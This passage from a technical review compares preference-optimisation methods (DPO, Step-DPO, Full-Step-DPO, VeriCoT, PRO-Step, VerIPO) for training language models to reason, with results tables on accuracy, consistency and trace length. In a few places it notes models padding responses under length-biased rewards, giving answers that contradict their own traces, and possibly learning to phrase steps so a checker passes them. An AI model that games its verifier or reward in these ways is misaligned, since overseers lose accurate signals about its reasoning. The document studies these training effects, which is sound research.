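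DPO is nevertheless known for making responses longer, likely in part because of the preferences it usually trains on. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement that PPO got from learned reward models in RLHF. Their experiments used PPO, but Xu, Fu and colleagues' proof implies that DPO has no protection against the same flaw.

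Designers of reasoning models have used preference pairs to make reasoning traces longer or shorter. VerIPO, a method for video questions, selects the longest correct trace as the chosen response. Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used "long-to-short" DPO, which favors shorter correct traces. An answer checker and a token count are enough to build either kind of pair, so neither guarantees sound reasoning. If the contradictory rollout in the train example were the shortest correct one, a rule that prefers short correct traces would choose it.

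A method can also shorten traces by judging individual steps. *SSPO* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cuts a trace off after each step, appends a phrase such as "Thus, the answer is", and records the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. This probability is the step's value. Steps that raise it gain credit, and once it drops, the method leaves the later steps out of the update. SSPO adds the step values to the advantages of GRPO or DAPO and doesn't use preference pairs, despite its full name, Self-traced Step-wise Preference Optimization.

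| Test questions | Method | Accuracy (%) | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | GRPO | 18.1 | 1,439 |
| AIME 2024 | GRPO with SSPO | 19.6 | 908 |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | 14.4 | 1,036 |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO with SSPO | 14.7 | 999 |
| Medical exams, English | GRPO | 71.1 | 425 |
| Medical exams, English | GRPO with SSPO | 70.4 | 410 |

Adding SSPO to GRPO made responses to the AIME questions 37% shorter without reducing accuracy. The 1.5-point gain in accuracy is too small to mean much, since the competition has only 30 questions a year. Responses to the medical exam questions had little excess length to remove. Like Math-Shepherd's labels, SSPO's values can also favour a faulty step that leads to the right answer.

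Step-level judgement can lengthen traces too. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH with the sum of an outcome reward and a process reward model's score. When they tripled the length of training, responses grew from 410 to 981 tokens and the process score rose from 0.65 to 0.91, but accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%. Preference pairs labelled by the same process reward model might well favour long traces too. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to find the first mistake in each wrong rollout, but gives no positive credit for the correct steps before it, because such credit can lead the policy to pad its responses.

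### When longer traces help

Longer traces are most useful when the problem needs the extra steps and the model has learned how to use them. Yeo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate either long or short traces before reinforcement learning. With long traces, its accuracy on their MATH subset passed 70% and was still improving, while with short ones it levelled off below 55%. Reinforcement learning then added over 3 points to the long-trace model's accuracy and almost nothing to the short-trace model's. However, the long and short traces came from different teacher models, so length was not the only difference.

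With the same number of training samples, a context window of 8K tokens gave better results than either 4K or 16K. Yeo and colleagues suggest that a model needs more training before it can make full use of a larger window.

On questions that mainly test knowledge, reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Xu, Cheng and colleagues compared direct answers with reasoned ones on English-language medical exam questions, where reasoning spoiled 452 right answers and corrected 505 wrong ones. On the Chinese exams it spoiled 178 and corrected 868, and on their mathematics questions they found no case of harm.

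Outcome-only training can lengthen traces without improving accuracy. In *ERR+* (2026), GRPO raised the average response length on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, from 6,266 to 7,440 tokens, while accuracy stayed at about 52%. Adding a reward for steps that reduce the model's uncertainty, and then a stage that trains for efficiency, cut the average to 5,109 tokens and raised accuracy to 58%.

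Length is also not a dependable sign of which answers are right. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared length with other signals of correctness, including agreement between repeated answers and the model's own probabilities, across eight models. Length transferred least well between sets of questions.

A length curve can still reveal certain failures. An average near the context limit suggests that many responses never reach an answer, and an average of nine tokens means the model has stopped reasoning. Separate curves for right and wrong answers are more informative, because GRPO's bias should appear as wrong answers that keep getting longer while right ones don't. A person or a program has to read traces of ordinary length, because 900 tokens can contain a proof, a paragraph repeated ten times or a sum that contradicts the answer.

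## Experiments with preference pairs chosen by a verifier

To turn a verifier's judgement into preference pairs, some methods sort whole traces by whether the answer is right, some contrast a wrong step with a correct one, and some check whether the trace's logic holds. If a model improves after such training, the cause may be the verifier, the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, or just the additional data. Few studies include all three controls needed to separate these causes: pairs built without the verifier, training on the chosen responses alone, and a simpler method with equally many examples.

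### Pairing right answers with wrong ones

The simplest version needs only an answer checker. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, on the roughly 7,500 training questions of GSM8K. The model wrote 30 responses to each question, the checker separated right answers from wrong ones, and the researchers formed ten pairs, each with a right response chosen and a wrong one rejected. They then minimised the DPO loss with an added likelihood term:

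$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|},\qquad \alpha=1$$

This term, the usual countermeasure to likelihood displacement, was divided by the length of the chosen response. The trained model was then the starting point and reference model for another round, in which it generated new responses to the same questions.

In the train example, this method would pair the four rollouts that answer 16:25, as chosen responses, with the four that don't, as rejected ones. Like an outcome reward, it would favor the contradictory rollout over the one with the slip. The experiment therefore tests preference training but not process verification.

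The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Supervised, chosen responses only | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with likelihood term, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

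On GSM8K, combining DPO with the likelihood term worked much better than using either alone. Plain DPO made the chosen responses less probable as training went on. Supervised training made the chosen responses more probable, but it raised the probability of the rejected ones almost as much.

With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO gradient on the chosen trace's log-probability starts at 0.05, compared with 0.01 from the added likelihood term for a trace of 100 tokens. However, the DPO gradient shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair, while the gradient from the likelihood term does not.

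The supervised row uses the same chosen responses without the rejected ones, so comparing it with the first round of preference training shows the effect of the pairing. Adding the rejected responses raised the score by 8 points on GSM8K, 5 on ARC and only 1 on MATH.

Pang and colleagues also tested whether later rounds helped only because they added more data. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while running a second round instead raised it to 78.0%. New responses from the improved model were therefore more useful than extra responses from the old one. A fourth round added only half a point. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 5,000 in the third because the model gave too few wrong answers to reject. GRPO has the same limitation when every rollout in a group succeeds.

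Random guessing gets about a quarter of ARC questions right, so some chosen traces probably contained bad reasoning. Accuracy rose anyway, but Pang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether the reasoning improved.

### Contrasting a wrong step with a correct one

Rejecting a whole response can also penalise the correct steps in it. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, argue that this is why ordinary DPO does little for long mathematical solutions, where the first error often comes midway. Their method trains on single steps. Suppose the model answers the train question like this:

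1. 95 minutes is 1 hour and 35 minutes.
2. One hour after 14:50 is 15:50.
3. 50 plus 35 is 75, so 35 minutes after 15:50 is 16:15.
4. The train arrives at 16:15.

The answer is wrong, so the solution enters the pool of errors. A person or GPT-4 checks the steps in order and stops at the first wrong one, step 3. The model then continues several times from the end of step 2, and the method takes a correct third step from these attempts, such as "50 plus 35 is 85, so 35 minutes after 15:50 is 16:25". The correct version of step 3 is the chosen response $s_w$ and the faulty one is the rejected response $s_l$. The question $x$ and the two correct steps $s_{<3}$ form the prompt. The loss is the DPO loss for this longer prompt and shorter response:

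$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x,s_{<3})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w\mid x,s_{<3})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x,s_{<3})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l\mid x,s_{<3})}\right)\right]$$

The pair excludes step 4 because that step follows from step 3, and penalising it would penalise the model for drawing a conclusion consistent with its reasoning.

The problem that Lai and colleagues describe arises only when the two responses begin differently. If both responses contain the same first two steps, those steps contribute equally to both log-ratios and cancel out of the ordinary DPO loss. But separately sampled solutions usually differ in wording even where their steps are correct, and the update then makes the losing solution's correct steps less probable.

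Step-DPO would collect the rollout with the slip because its answer is wrong. If the answer counts as a step, the resulting pair would contrast 16:25 with 16:52 after a correct sum, which would directly train the model to give an answer consistent with its working. Step-DPO never collects the contradictory rollout because its answer is right.

Lai and colleagues raised the MATH scores of models with over 70 billion parameters by nearly 3 points, using about 10,000 preference pairs and fewer than 500 training steps. They also found that correct reasoning steps written by the model itself worked better than steps written by people or GPT-4, which the model would have been less likely to produce. Their comparison with ordinary DPO doesn't isolate any one cause, because their method both compares single steps instead of whole solutions and adds an outside judge's knowledge of where the error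 is.

### Inducing errors and weighting steps

In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) get a similar contrast without a step checker. They take a solution with the right answer, cut it after a randomly chosen step, and have the model continue at a higher sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 per step to at most 1.4, because an abrupt increase could produce garbled text. If the new ending gives a wrong answer, they use it as the rejected response and the original ending as the chosen one. The error lies somewhere after the cut, though not necessarily in the next step. They train the model on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones.

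The method assumes that a solution with the right answer has sound steps. Lu and colleagues checked 87 such solutions by hand and found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. Their questions had open-ended answers, and the error rate could be much higher for multiple-choice questions.

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, use all the steps of both solutions. A process reward model gives step $i$ a score $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and the update multiplies that step's gradient by

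$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}\ \text{ in the chosen solution,}\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}\ \text{ in the rejected one.}$$

Steps that look right therefore count most in the chosen solution, and steps that look wrong count most in the rejected one. With the paper's setting of $\gamma=0.5$, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 for the four steps of the faulty train solution would give weights of 0.20, 0.21, 0.29 and 0.30, which emphasize the error only mildly.

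The weights in each solution also add up to 1, so a solution with many steps gets no more total weight than one with few. Some of the method's advantage over ordinary DPO may come from this normalisation. The scores seem to matter too, since accuracy fell when $\gamma$ was too close to zero.

To save labeling effort when training the process reward model, Xu, Mao and colleagues label every step by whether the final answer is correct. As with Math-Shepherd's labels, a faulty step can score well. For example, the sum in the contradictory rollout would get a label of 1, while the correct sum in the rollout with the slip would get 0.

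Both studies trained MetaMath-Mistral-7B, a small mathematics model, so their results can share a table (accuracy in percent).

| Training | Study | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | both | 77.7 | 28.2 |
| DPO | Lu and colleagues | 81.0 | 28.7 |
| DPO with more pairs | Lu and colleagues | 81.4 | 29.0 |
| Step-Controlled DPO | Lu and colleagues | 81.7 | 29.3 |
| DPO | Xu, Mao and colleagues | 70.7 | 24.8 |
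| Step-DPO | Xu, Mao and colleagues | 79.6 | 28.9 |
| Full-Step-DPO | Xu, Mao and colleagues | 81.4 | 30.5 |

The third row is a control with about as many pairs as Step-Controlled DPO used, which separates the effect of the induced errors from that of extra data. Step-Controlled DPO scored 0.3 points higher than the control on each test, which on GSM8K is four problems out of 1,319. The gains on MATH were larger for Lu and colleagues' two other 7-billion-parameter models, at about 2 points each. The induced errors seem to have a real but small effect.

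The two results for ordinary DPO are harder to reconcile. Starting from the same model, DPO raised the GSM8K score by 3.3 points in one study and lowered it by 7.0 in the other. Xu, Mao and colleagues also saw a model based on Qwen2-7B fall from 88.3% to 27.3% after DPO, and they regard DPO on whole solutions as unstable. But they list a $\beta$ of 0.05 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ for preference training, while Lu and colleagues used 0.5 and $10^{-7}$ for the model common to both studies. The lower $\beta$ and higher learning rate let the policy move much further from the reference, so DPO's stability seems to depend on careful tuning. The studies also built their pairs differently, so the settings may not fully explain the difference. Still, with the higher $\beta$, the lower learning rate and more pairs, ordinary DPO equalled Full-Step-DPO on GSM8K, though not on MATH.

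Xu, Mao and colleagues tested Step-DPO on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Scores on GSM8K and MATH changed by between −0.8 and +1.9 points, well below the main gain reported for larger models. Full-Step-DPO improved all of these scores, by 1.0 to 3.7 points, but it changed the solutions, the scorer and the loss at the same time, so we can't tell from the overall scores which change mattered.

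Other methods choose the branching point differently. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe several that use tree search to estimate the value of alternative next steps, then pair a high-value step with a low-value one. *GPO* (2025) starts both responses at a critical step and beat ordinary DPO by 1 to 7 points in all seven comparisons it reports. It also proves that step-level DPO has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by its advantage, if that advantage determines the preference.

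### Checking the logic of a trace

*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir et al., 2025) judges a trace without knowing the right answer. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translates each step into a logical formula. A solver, a program that can determine whether one formula follows from others, then checks the step against what the trace has already established. The step passes if it follows from the earlier ones and fails if it contradicts them. If it does neither, the language model looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common sense, and the step passes if it follows once these premises are added.

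In one example, a trace states that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 years old in 2023. This doesn't follow formally from the birth year alone, so the checker has to add the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. If the answer counts as a step, the contradictory train rollout and the one with the slip should both fail such a check.

Feng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate traces from Claude that had passed the check. They then applied DPO to pairs of traces for the same question, one that passed and one that failed. The table gives results in percent on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles. "Verified and correct" is the share of all responses that pass the check and have the right answer.

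| Test | Training | Pass rate | Verified and correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | Imitating random traces | 22.9 | 19.6 | 78.5 |
| BioASQ | Imitating passing traces | 22.9 | 19.6 | 79.7 |
| BioASQ | The same, then DPO | 26.8 | 22.3 | 79.4 |
| ProofWriter | Imitating random traces | 24.6 | 17.6 | 47.3 |
| ProofWriter | Imitating passing traces | 23.2 | 18.9 | 51.1 |
| ProofWriter | The same, then DPO | 27.8 | 23.0 | 51.8 |

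Averaged over the two sets, DPO raised the pass rate by 4.3 points (18.4% in relative terms) and the share of verified correct answers by 3.4 points (17.7%). Accuracy hardly changed, and nearly three quarters of the traces still failed.

Comparing the two imitation rows isolates the verifier's effect as a filter for supervised training. Filtering raised accuracy but not the pass rate, which improved only once the model had failing traces to learn from, and this suggests that the rejected examples mattered. But DPO also added a stage of training, and Feng and colleagues had no control with random pairs or pairs sorted by answer. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of the pairing from that of the extra training, or show what the logic check added to the pairs.

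The checker can miss errors in two ways. The language model may mistranslate a step, so that the solver proves a different claim from the one in the trace, or it may supply a false premise from which a bad step follows. Feng and colleagues use a second model to judge the premises, and acknowledge that a proof about the formulas cannot guarantee that the original text is correct. After DPO, about 17% of the ProofWriter traces that passed the checker had wrong answers.

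Wrongly rejecting sound traces may be the larger problem. Before DPO, only about a quarter of the correct BioASQ responses passed the check. The most common reason for failure was a step for which the checker found no support, and a human reader would probably have accepted some of those steps.

The same checker both chose the pairs and scored the results, so the model could have learned to phrase its steps in ways that are easier to translate. *TUR-DPO* (2026), which uses a verifier to select pairs and weight them in training, includes controls for this circularity. Replacing the training-time verifier with an independent one did not change the main trends. Selecting pairs without the verifier made results more variable but preserved the relative gains.

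A model can also avoid unsupported claims by making fewer claims. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) guards against this when training a model to write patient summaries. It selects the version of the model with the fewest unsupported claims, but only from those whose summaries keep at least 95% of their original length and lose no more than half a claim on average. It also compares DPO with supervised training on the chosen summaries, to isolate the effect of training on pairs. A second comparison, with picking the best of eight drafts, tests whether using the verifier only to select drafts works as well without any training.

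Some checkers avoid part of the translation problem. *Code Consistency Preference Optimization Verification for Language Model Alignment* (2026) filters reasoning steps by running code, which should catch a false sum but could pass a correct calculation of the wrong quantity. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to reason in a form that a solver can check directly, and compares DPO with supervised training on shared data sets. With 4 billion parameters, both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while 25 others were solved only by the DPO version and 8 only by the supervised version. With 27 billion parameters, DPO raised the share of answers that were both verified and correct by 4.6 points. As in the VeriCoT experiment, preference training made the reasoning easier to verify without greatly expanding the range of problems the model could solve.

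### Separating the verifier from the pairing

*PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) comes closest to measuring the two contributions separately. Its model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answers questions by searching Wikipedia, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. A badly chosen search can still lead to the right answer by luck, so the verifier judges whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved documents support it. A larger model, QwQ-32B, labelled the steps of 31,728 attempts, and the verifier, an 8-billion-parameter model, learned from these labels to write a justification followed by a verdict.

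To build the pairs, Kim and colleagues grow a tree of possible next steps and give each step the value

$$V(s)=\bar Q(s)+\alpha\,\hat r(s)$$

where $\bar Q(s)$ is the average quality of the branches that follow and $\hat r(s)$ is the verifier's verdict, 0 or 1. When two alternatives from the same point differ in value by more than a threshold, the better one becomes the chosen step and the other the rejected step. This gave 15,877 pairs from 5,000 questions.

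They then compared three training methods on the process-supervised data. DPO used the pairs, and supervised training used only the chosen steps. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad, used the verifier's step labels. A fourth run used DPO with pairs built from final-answer quality alone. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer on five question sets.

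| Training | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.5 | 38.7 | 44.1 | 36.8 | 12.5 | 34.5 |
| Supervised | 38.8 | 36.7 | 32.9 | 31.2 | 11.3 | 30.2 |
| KTO | 41.8 | 32.3 | 36.1 | 20.8 | 8.9 | 28.0 |
| DPO without the verifier | 38.5 | 36.8 | 41.4 | 34.4 | 12.3 | 32.7 |

Adding the rejected steps improved results by 4.3 points over supervised training, and using the verifier to construct the pairs improved them by 1.8. However, about half of DPO's lead over supervised training comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, and the lead is 2 points or less on three of the five datasets.

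The comparison with KTO is less informative than the 6.5-point gap suggests. KTO's labels reflected only the verifier's verdicts, while DPO's pairs also reflected how each branch turned out, so the methods differed in the information they used as well as in pairing. KTO also did especially badly on Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions. Without Bamboogle, KTO and supervised training both score just under 30%, and DPO scores 34%.

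On 500 sampled labels, QwQ-32B and Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa agreement score of 0.61 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so the verifier learned from fairly noisy labels. When Kim and colleagues added pairs with traces regenerated from the verifier's feedback, average exact match dropped by 10.7 points. They attribute the drop to the traces having drifted from the way the model normally searches and reasons. This fits Lai and colleagues' finding that a model learns best from steps it would have written itself.

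### Grading traces instead of passing or failing them

A verifier that also considers the answer may judge little besides the answer. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) prevents this by discarding every trace with a wrong answer before comparing the rest for quality. In the train example, this would keep the three sound rollouts and the contradictory one but discard the rollout with the slip, so the model couldn't learn from sound reasoning with a wrong answer.

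In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) keep wrong answers and give them partial credit. A judge model scores each trace for correctness, efficiency and coherence, giving about 0.5 to a trace with one minor arithmetic error and about 0.2 to a fundamentally flawed one. The researchers prompted models to solve each of 450 problems with eight strategies, such as working backwards, and then trained in two stages. The first stage pairs the best-scoring strategy with each of the others. The second mainly pairs a repaired trace with an original one that used the same strategy. The share of problems on which the models chose the best strategy rose from 35–46% to 68–78%, and accuracy rose by up to 6.6 points on problems like those in training.

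Mohsin and colleagues prove that DPO recovers the judge's scores as its implicit reward, assuming that a trace scoring higher by $\Delta U$ is preferred with probability $\sigma(\Delta U)$. This probability is at most 73% when scores run from 0 to 1. In the pairs they build, however, the higher-scoring trace is always preferred, so the implicit reward no longer converges to the judge's scores, and the scores mainly determine which pairs the method forms.

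Labels are also least reliable for close calls. In *TUR-DPO*'s data, people agreed with 72% of the labels when the judge's confidence was about 0.61, and with 90% when it was about 0.88. A quarter of the pairs in Mohsin and colleagues' second stage differ by less than 0.15. They include these pairs to teach fine distinctions, but some of the labels are probably wrong. Their method combines graded scores, strategy prompts and repaired traces, so we can't tell from its overall gains how much the grading contributes.

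### Training a model to solve and to check

The pairs can also train the policy to act as a verifier. In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) used DPO to train two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on pairs built from 2,000 GSM8K problems. One copy learned from *forward* pairs, which contrast a correct solution with a wrong one. The other learned from *backward* pairs, in which the model checks a proposed answer and the chosen response gives the right verdict. In the tests, each model solved a problem and then checked its own answer.

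| Model | Accuracy (%) | Own errors it caught | Correct answers it rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.1 | 40 of 59 | 13.4 |
| Forward pairs | 86.6 | 21 of 47 | 10.2 |
| Backward pairs | 83.6 | 19 of 41 | 4.3 |

Forward pairs improved accuracy, and backward pairs reduced false alarms. The error counts are calculated from the published percentages and the number of test problems (350 for the first two models and 250 for the third). The accuracy gain is about 12 problems, so it is only suggestive. The comparison isolates what the pairs teach, since the model and training method were the same. It doesn't measure the benefit of pairing, because there was no supervised control, and it doesn't test a process verifier, because the labels came from known answers.

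Both kinds of training made the model catch a smaller share of its own errors. Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training makes a model more confident in its outputs. The forward model's decline may also be partly because the errors that remain after training are the hardest to notice. The backward model rejected about 11% of all its answers, compared with 23% for the untrained model, so much of its improvement on false alarms seems to come from approving more answers of every kind. If a developer had such a model label its own traces for the next round of pairs, more of its wrong solutions would be labeled correct.

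## The VerIPO experiment on video reasoning

The studies of preference pairs described so far measured accuracy, or the share of traces that pass a checker, but not how often a model's answer contradicts its own trace. In *VerIPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this at each stage of training. Their method alternates GRPO with DPO, using a verifier between the two to turn GRPO's rollouts into preference pairs. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same vision model as in GRPO-CARE, and tested it on questions about videos.

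### The training loop

Worked solutions for video questions are expensive to write by hand and noisy when generated by a program, so Li and colleagues began with reinforcement learning instead of training the model to imitate such solutions. GRPO on video questions alone made responses shorter. They therefore added an initial stage, called *reasoning activation*, that applies GRPO to about 70,000 questions on text and images, including 30,000 mathematics problems. A second GRPO stage used about 47,000 questions, half of them about videos. They then used the verifier to build preference pairs, trained the model on those pairs with DPO, and ran another round of GRPO.

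GRPO uses an outcome reward of up to 1 for the answer and 0.5 for the format. Multiple-choice answers are scored as right or wrong, while distance estimates earn partial credit. Training uses no KL penalty and skips groups in which all eight rollouts earn the same reward.

After the first round, the researchers also dropped 80% of the questions that the model had answered correctly in all eight rollouts, leaving 24,653. By these figures, the model had answered about 28,000 of the 47,000 questions, or six in ten, correctly every time.

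### Four checks and the pairs they produce

The verifier applies four checks to each rollout:

- *Accuracy*: the answer must be right by GRPO's own scoring rule. A distance estimate counts as right if it scores above 0.6 out of 1.
- *Consistency*: Qwen3-8B, a small language model, reads the question and the trace and extracts the answer that the trace reaches. A rule compares it with the answer the policy gave.
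- *Repetition*: a rule looks for repeated sentences in the trace.
- *Length*: longer traces take priority as chosen examples.

Only the consistency check evaluates the reasoning, and it covers only the reasoning's conclusion. The checks yield four kinds of preference pair, one of which has two forms.

| Kind of pair | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | the longest rollout that passes every check | a random rollout with a wrong answer |
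| Repetition | the longest correct rollout without repetition | a repetitive rollout, cut to 1,024 tokens |
| Reflective | wrong attempts, then a correct one, joined by phrases of second thoughts | two or more different wrong attempts in a row |
| Consistency, sound trace but wrong answer | the same trace with the answer it reaches | the original rollout |
| Consistency, faulty trace but right answer | a random consistent rollout with the right answer | the original rollout |

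In the train example, the verifier would reject the contradictory rollout in favour of one of the three sound ones. It edits the rollout with the slip, so it doesn't have to rank that rollout against the contradictory one. The edited version keeps the correct sum, replaces 16:52 with 16:25, and becomes the chosen response. The original and edited responses share the same trace, which cancels out of the DPO loss, so the pair trains only the step from trace to answer. This could matter a good deal for video, since Huang and colleagues found that this kind of mismatch was the more common one in Video-R1.

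Reflective pairs apply only to questions that the model gets right at most a quarter of the time. If both responses in a pair open with the same wrong attempt, that attempt cancels too. But if they open with different wrong attempts, the update can make the one in the chosen response more probable.

When all eight rollouts fail, there is no correct trace to choose, so Li and colleagues have Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash write one. Gemini is a stronger model, so any improvement on these questions comes partly from imitating it. When all eight succeed, the question generally yields no pairs. A process verifier has its clearest mathematical advantage over GRPO in these groups, but VerIPO leaves that advantage unused on perhaps six questions in ten.

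### Consistency rose while accuracy stood still

The table shows the model's results, in percentages, at successive stages of the loop. Besides MMVU, it covers TOMATO, which tests reasoning about the order and direction of events.

| Stage | MMVU accuracy | MMVU consistent accuracy | MMVU inconsistency | TOMATO accuracy | TOMATO consistent accuracy | TOMATO inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
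| Reasoning activation | 65.8 | – | 5.9 | 28.3 | – | 15.3 |
| GRPO, round 1 | 66.6 | 60.7 | 13.3 | 31.4 | 26.5 | 17.4 |
| DPO, round 1 | 65.9 | 63.6 | 8.0 | 31.6 | 28.7 | 11.0 |
| GRPO, round 2 | 65.4 | 61.6 | 11.0 | 32.7 | 29.1 | 12.7 |
| DPO, round 2 | 66.9 | 66.1 | 2.2 | 31.5 | 31.0 | 2.5 |
| GRPO, round 3 | – | 64.3 | 3.0 | – | 31.0 | 2.7 |
| DPO, round 3 | 66.7 | 65.9 | 2.1 | 32.2 | 31.3 | 2.5 |

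The first round of GRPO on video more than doubled the inconsistency rate on MMVU. DPO then reduced it, a second round of GRPO raised it again, and a second round of DPO brought it down to about 2%. The rate followed the same pattern on TOMATO. On Video-MMMU, a set of questions about lectures and other instructional videos, the rate also fell overall, from 15.7% to 4.6%, but it fell during the second GRPO round instead of rising.

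Contradictions also became more common among correct answers when GRPO resumed. On MMVU, the share of correct answers with a contradictory trace was 8.9% after the first GRPO round, 3.5% after DPO, 5.8% after the second GRPO round and 1.2% after the second DPO round. These shares come from subtracting consistent accuracy from accuracy. Under Mroueh's formula, this share stays constant for each question, so the rise from 3.5% to 5.8% suggests that outcome reward did some harm beyond failing to correct bad traces. However, the rise is only 1.5 percentage points of all responses and seems to come from a single run.

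The first DPO round slightly lowered accuracy on MMVU, from 66.6% to 65.9%, but raised consistent accuracy from 60.7% to 63.6% because the traces agreed better with the answers. Averages over MMVU, TOMATO, Video-MMMU and VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, show this more clearly.

| Stage | Mean accuracy | Mean consistent accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prompted to reason | 39.9 | – | – |
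| Reasoning activation | 47.4 | – | – |
| GRPO, round 1 | 49.2 | 44.2 | 171 |
| DPO, round 1 | 48.9 | 45.8 | 209 |
| GRPO, round 2 | 49.1 | 45.6 | 202 |
| DPO, round 2 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 236 |
| GRPO, round 3 | – | 47.6 | 225 |
| DPO, round 3 | 49.3 | 48.2 | 281 |

Nearly all the gain in accuracy came before any preference training, mostly from GRPO on text and images. The rest of the loop added 0.1 points of accuracy and 4 points of consistent accuracy. Li and colleagues also ran the first DPO round from two other starting points, one that skipped reasoning activation and one that replaced it with supervised training. Across the three starting points and six test sets, DPO raised accuracy in 6 of 18 comparisons and lowered it in 10, with changes ranging from −2.6 to +0.9 points.

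The run with supervised training, which imitated Video-R1's 165,000 written traces before applying GRPO, suggests an alternative remedy. It used no verifier, yet its inconsistency rates were 6.4% on MMVU and 11.9% on TOMATO, about as low as VerIPO's after one DPO round. This agrees with earlier evidence from Uesato and colleagues and from Yu and colleagues for imitating good traces first. But the run's accuracy was on average 2.3 points lower than with reasoning activation and GRPO, which Li and colleagues blame on the quality of the traces.

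### What the control and the ablations isolate

The most useful control continued GRPO for a second round without DPO. Mean consistent accuracy slipped from 44.2% to 43.8%, and response length stayed the same. Replacing that second round with a round of DPO, using pairs from the same mix of images and videos, raised consistent accuracy to 46.0%, so longer training alone doesn't explain the improvement. The figures in the tables above come from a version of the loop that used only videos.

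Unlike this control, however, the DPO run used the consistency check, rejected examples, a preference for long traces and help from Gemini. The published experiments don't include a run trained only on the chosen responses, which would have shown how much the rejected ones added, or a run trained on pairs sorted by the answer alone, which would have shown how much the consistency check added.

Two ablations removed one kind of pair from the second DPO round. The table gives inconsistency rates in percent.

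| Second DPO round | MMVU | TOMATO |
|---|---|---|
| Before it (GRPO, round 2) | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Without consistency pairs | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| Without reflective pairs | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| With all pairs | 2.2 | 2.5 |

About half of the reduction remained without the consistency pairs, which were designed to produce it, probably because the chosen side of a single-turn pair must also pass the consistency check. Removing the reflective pairs hurt almost as much, which is harder to explain because their purpose is to teach second attempts. Perhaps a model that looks back over its work is more likely to notice a mismatch, or the ablated runs may simply have used fewer training pairs.

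### The cost of a DPO sample

Li and colleagues describe DPO as seven times faster than GRPO. On eight A800 GPUs, a GRPO round took 1,891 minutes for 24,653 samples (4.6 seconds each), and a DPO round took 242 minutes for 20,096 samples (0.7 seconds each).

A GRPO sample is a question for which the model must write eight responses and then learn from them, while a DPO sample is a pair of existing responses. GRPO took 0.58 seconds per response and DPO took 0.36, a ratio of 1.6. The DPO figure also excludes the work of making the pairs, which involved sampling the rollouts during GRPO, running Qwen3-8B over them and obtaining traces from Gemini.

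This loop uses DPO in addition to GRPO, and one round of each takes 2,133 minutes, 13% more than GRPO alone. DPO therefore saves time only when compared with a further round of GRPO. That comparison favors DPO, because four hours of it improved consistent accuracy in the control experiment and another round of GRPO did not. A round of GRPO took about 31 hours in the timing comparison.

### Why the traces grew

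Average response length rose from 171 to 281 tokens over the loop, increasing in every DPO round and falling slightly in the GRPO rounds between them. DPO would lengthen the responses even if the extra text were useless, because the chosen response in a single-turn or repetition pair is the longest one that qualifies, and a reflective response joins several attempts together. This makes the growth a less reliable sign of deeper reasoning than Li and colleagues take it to be.

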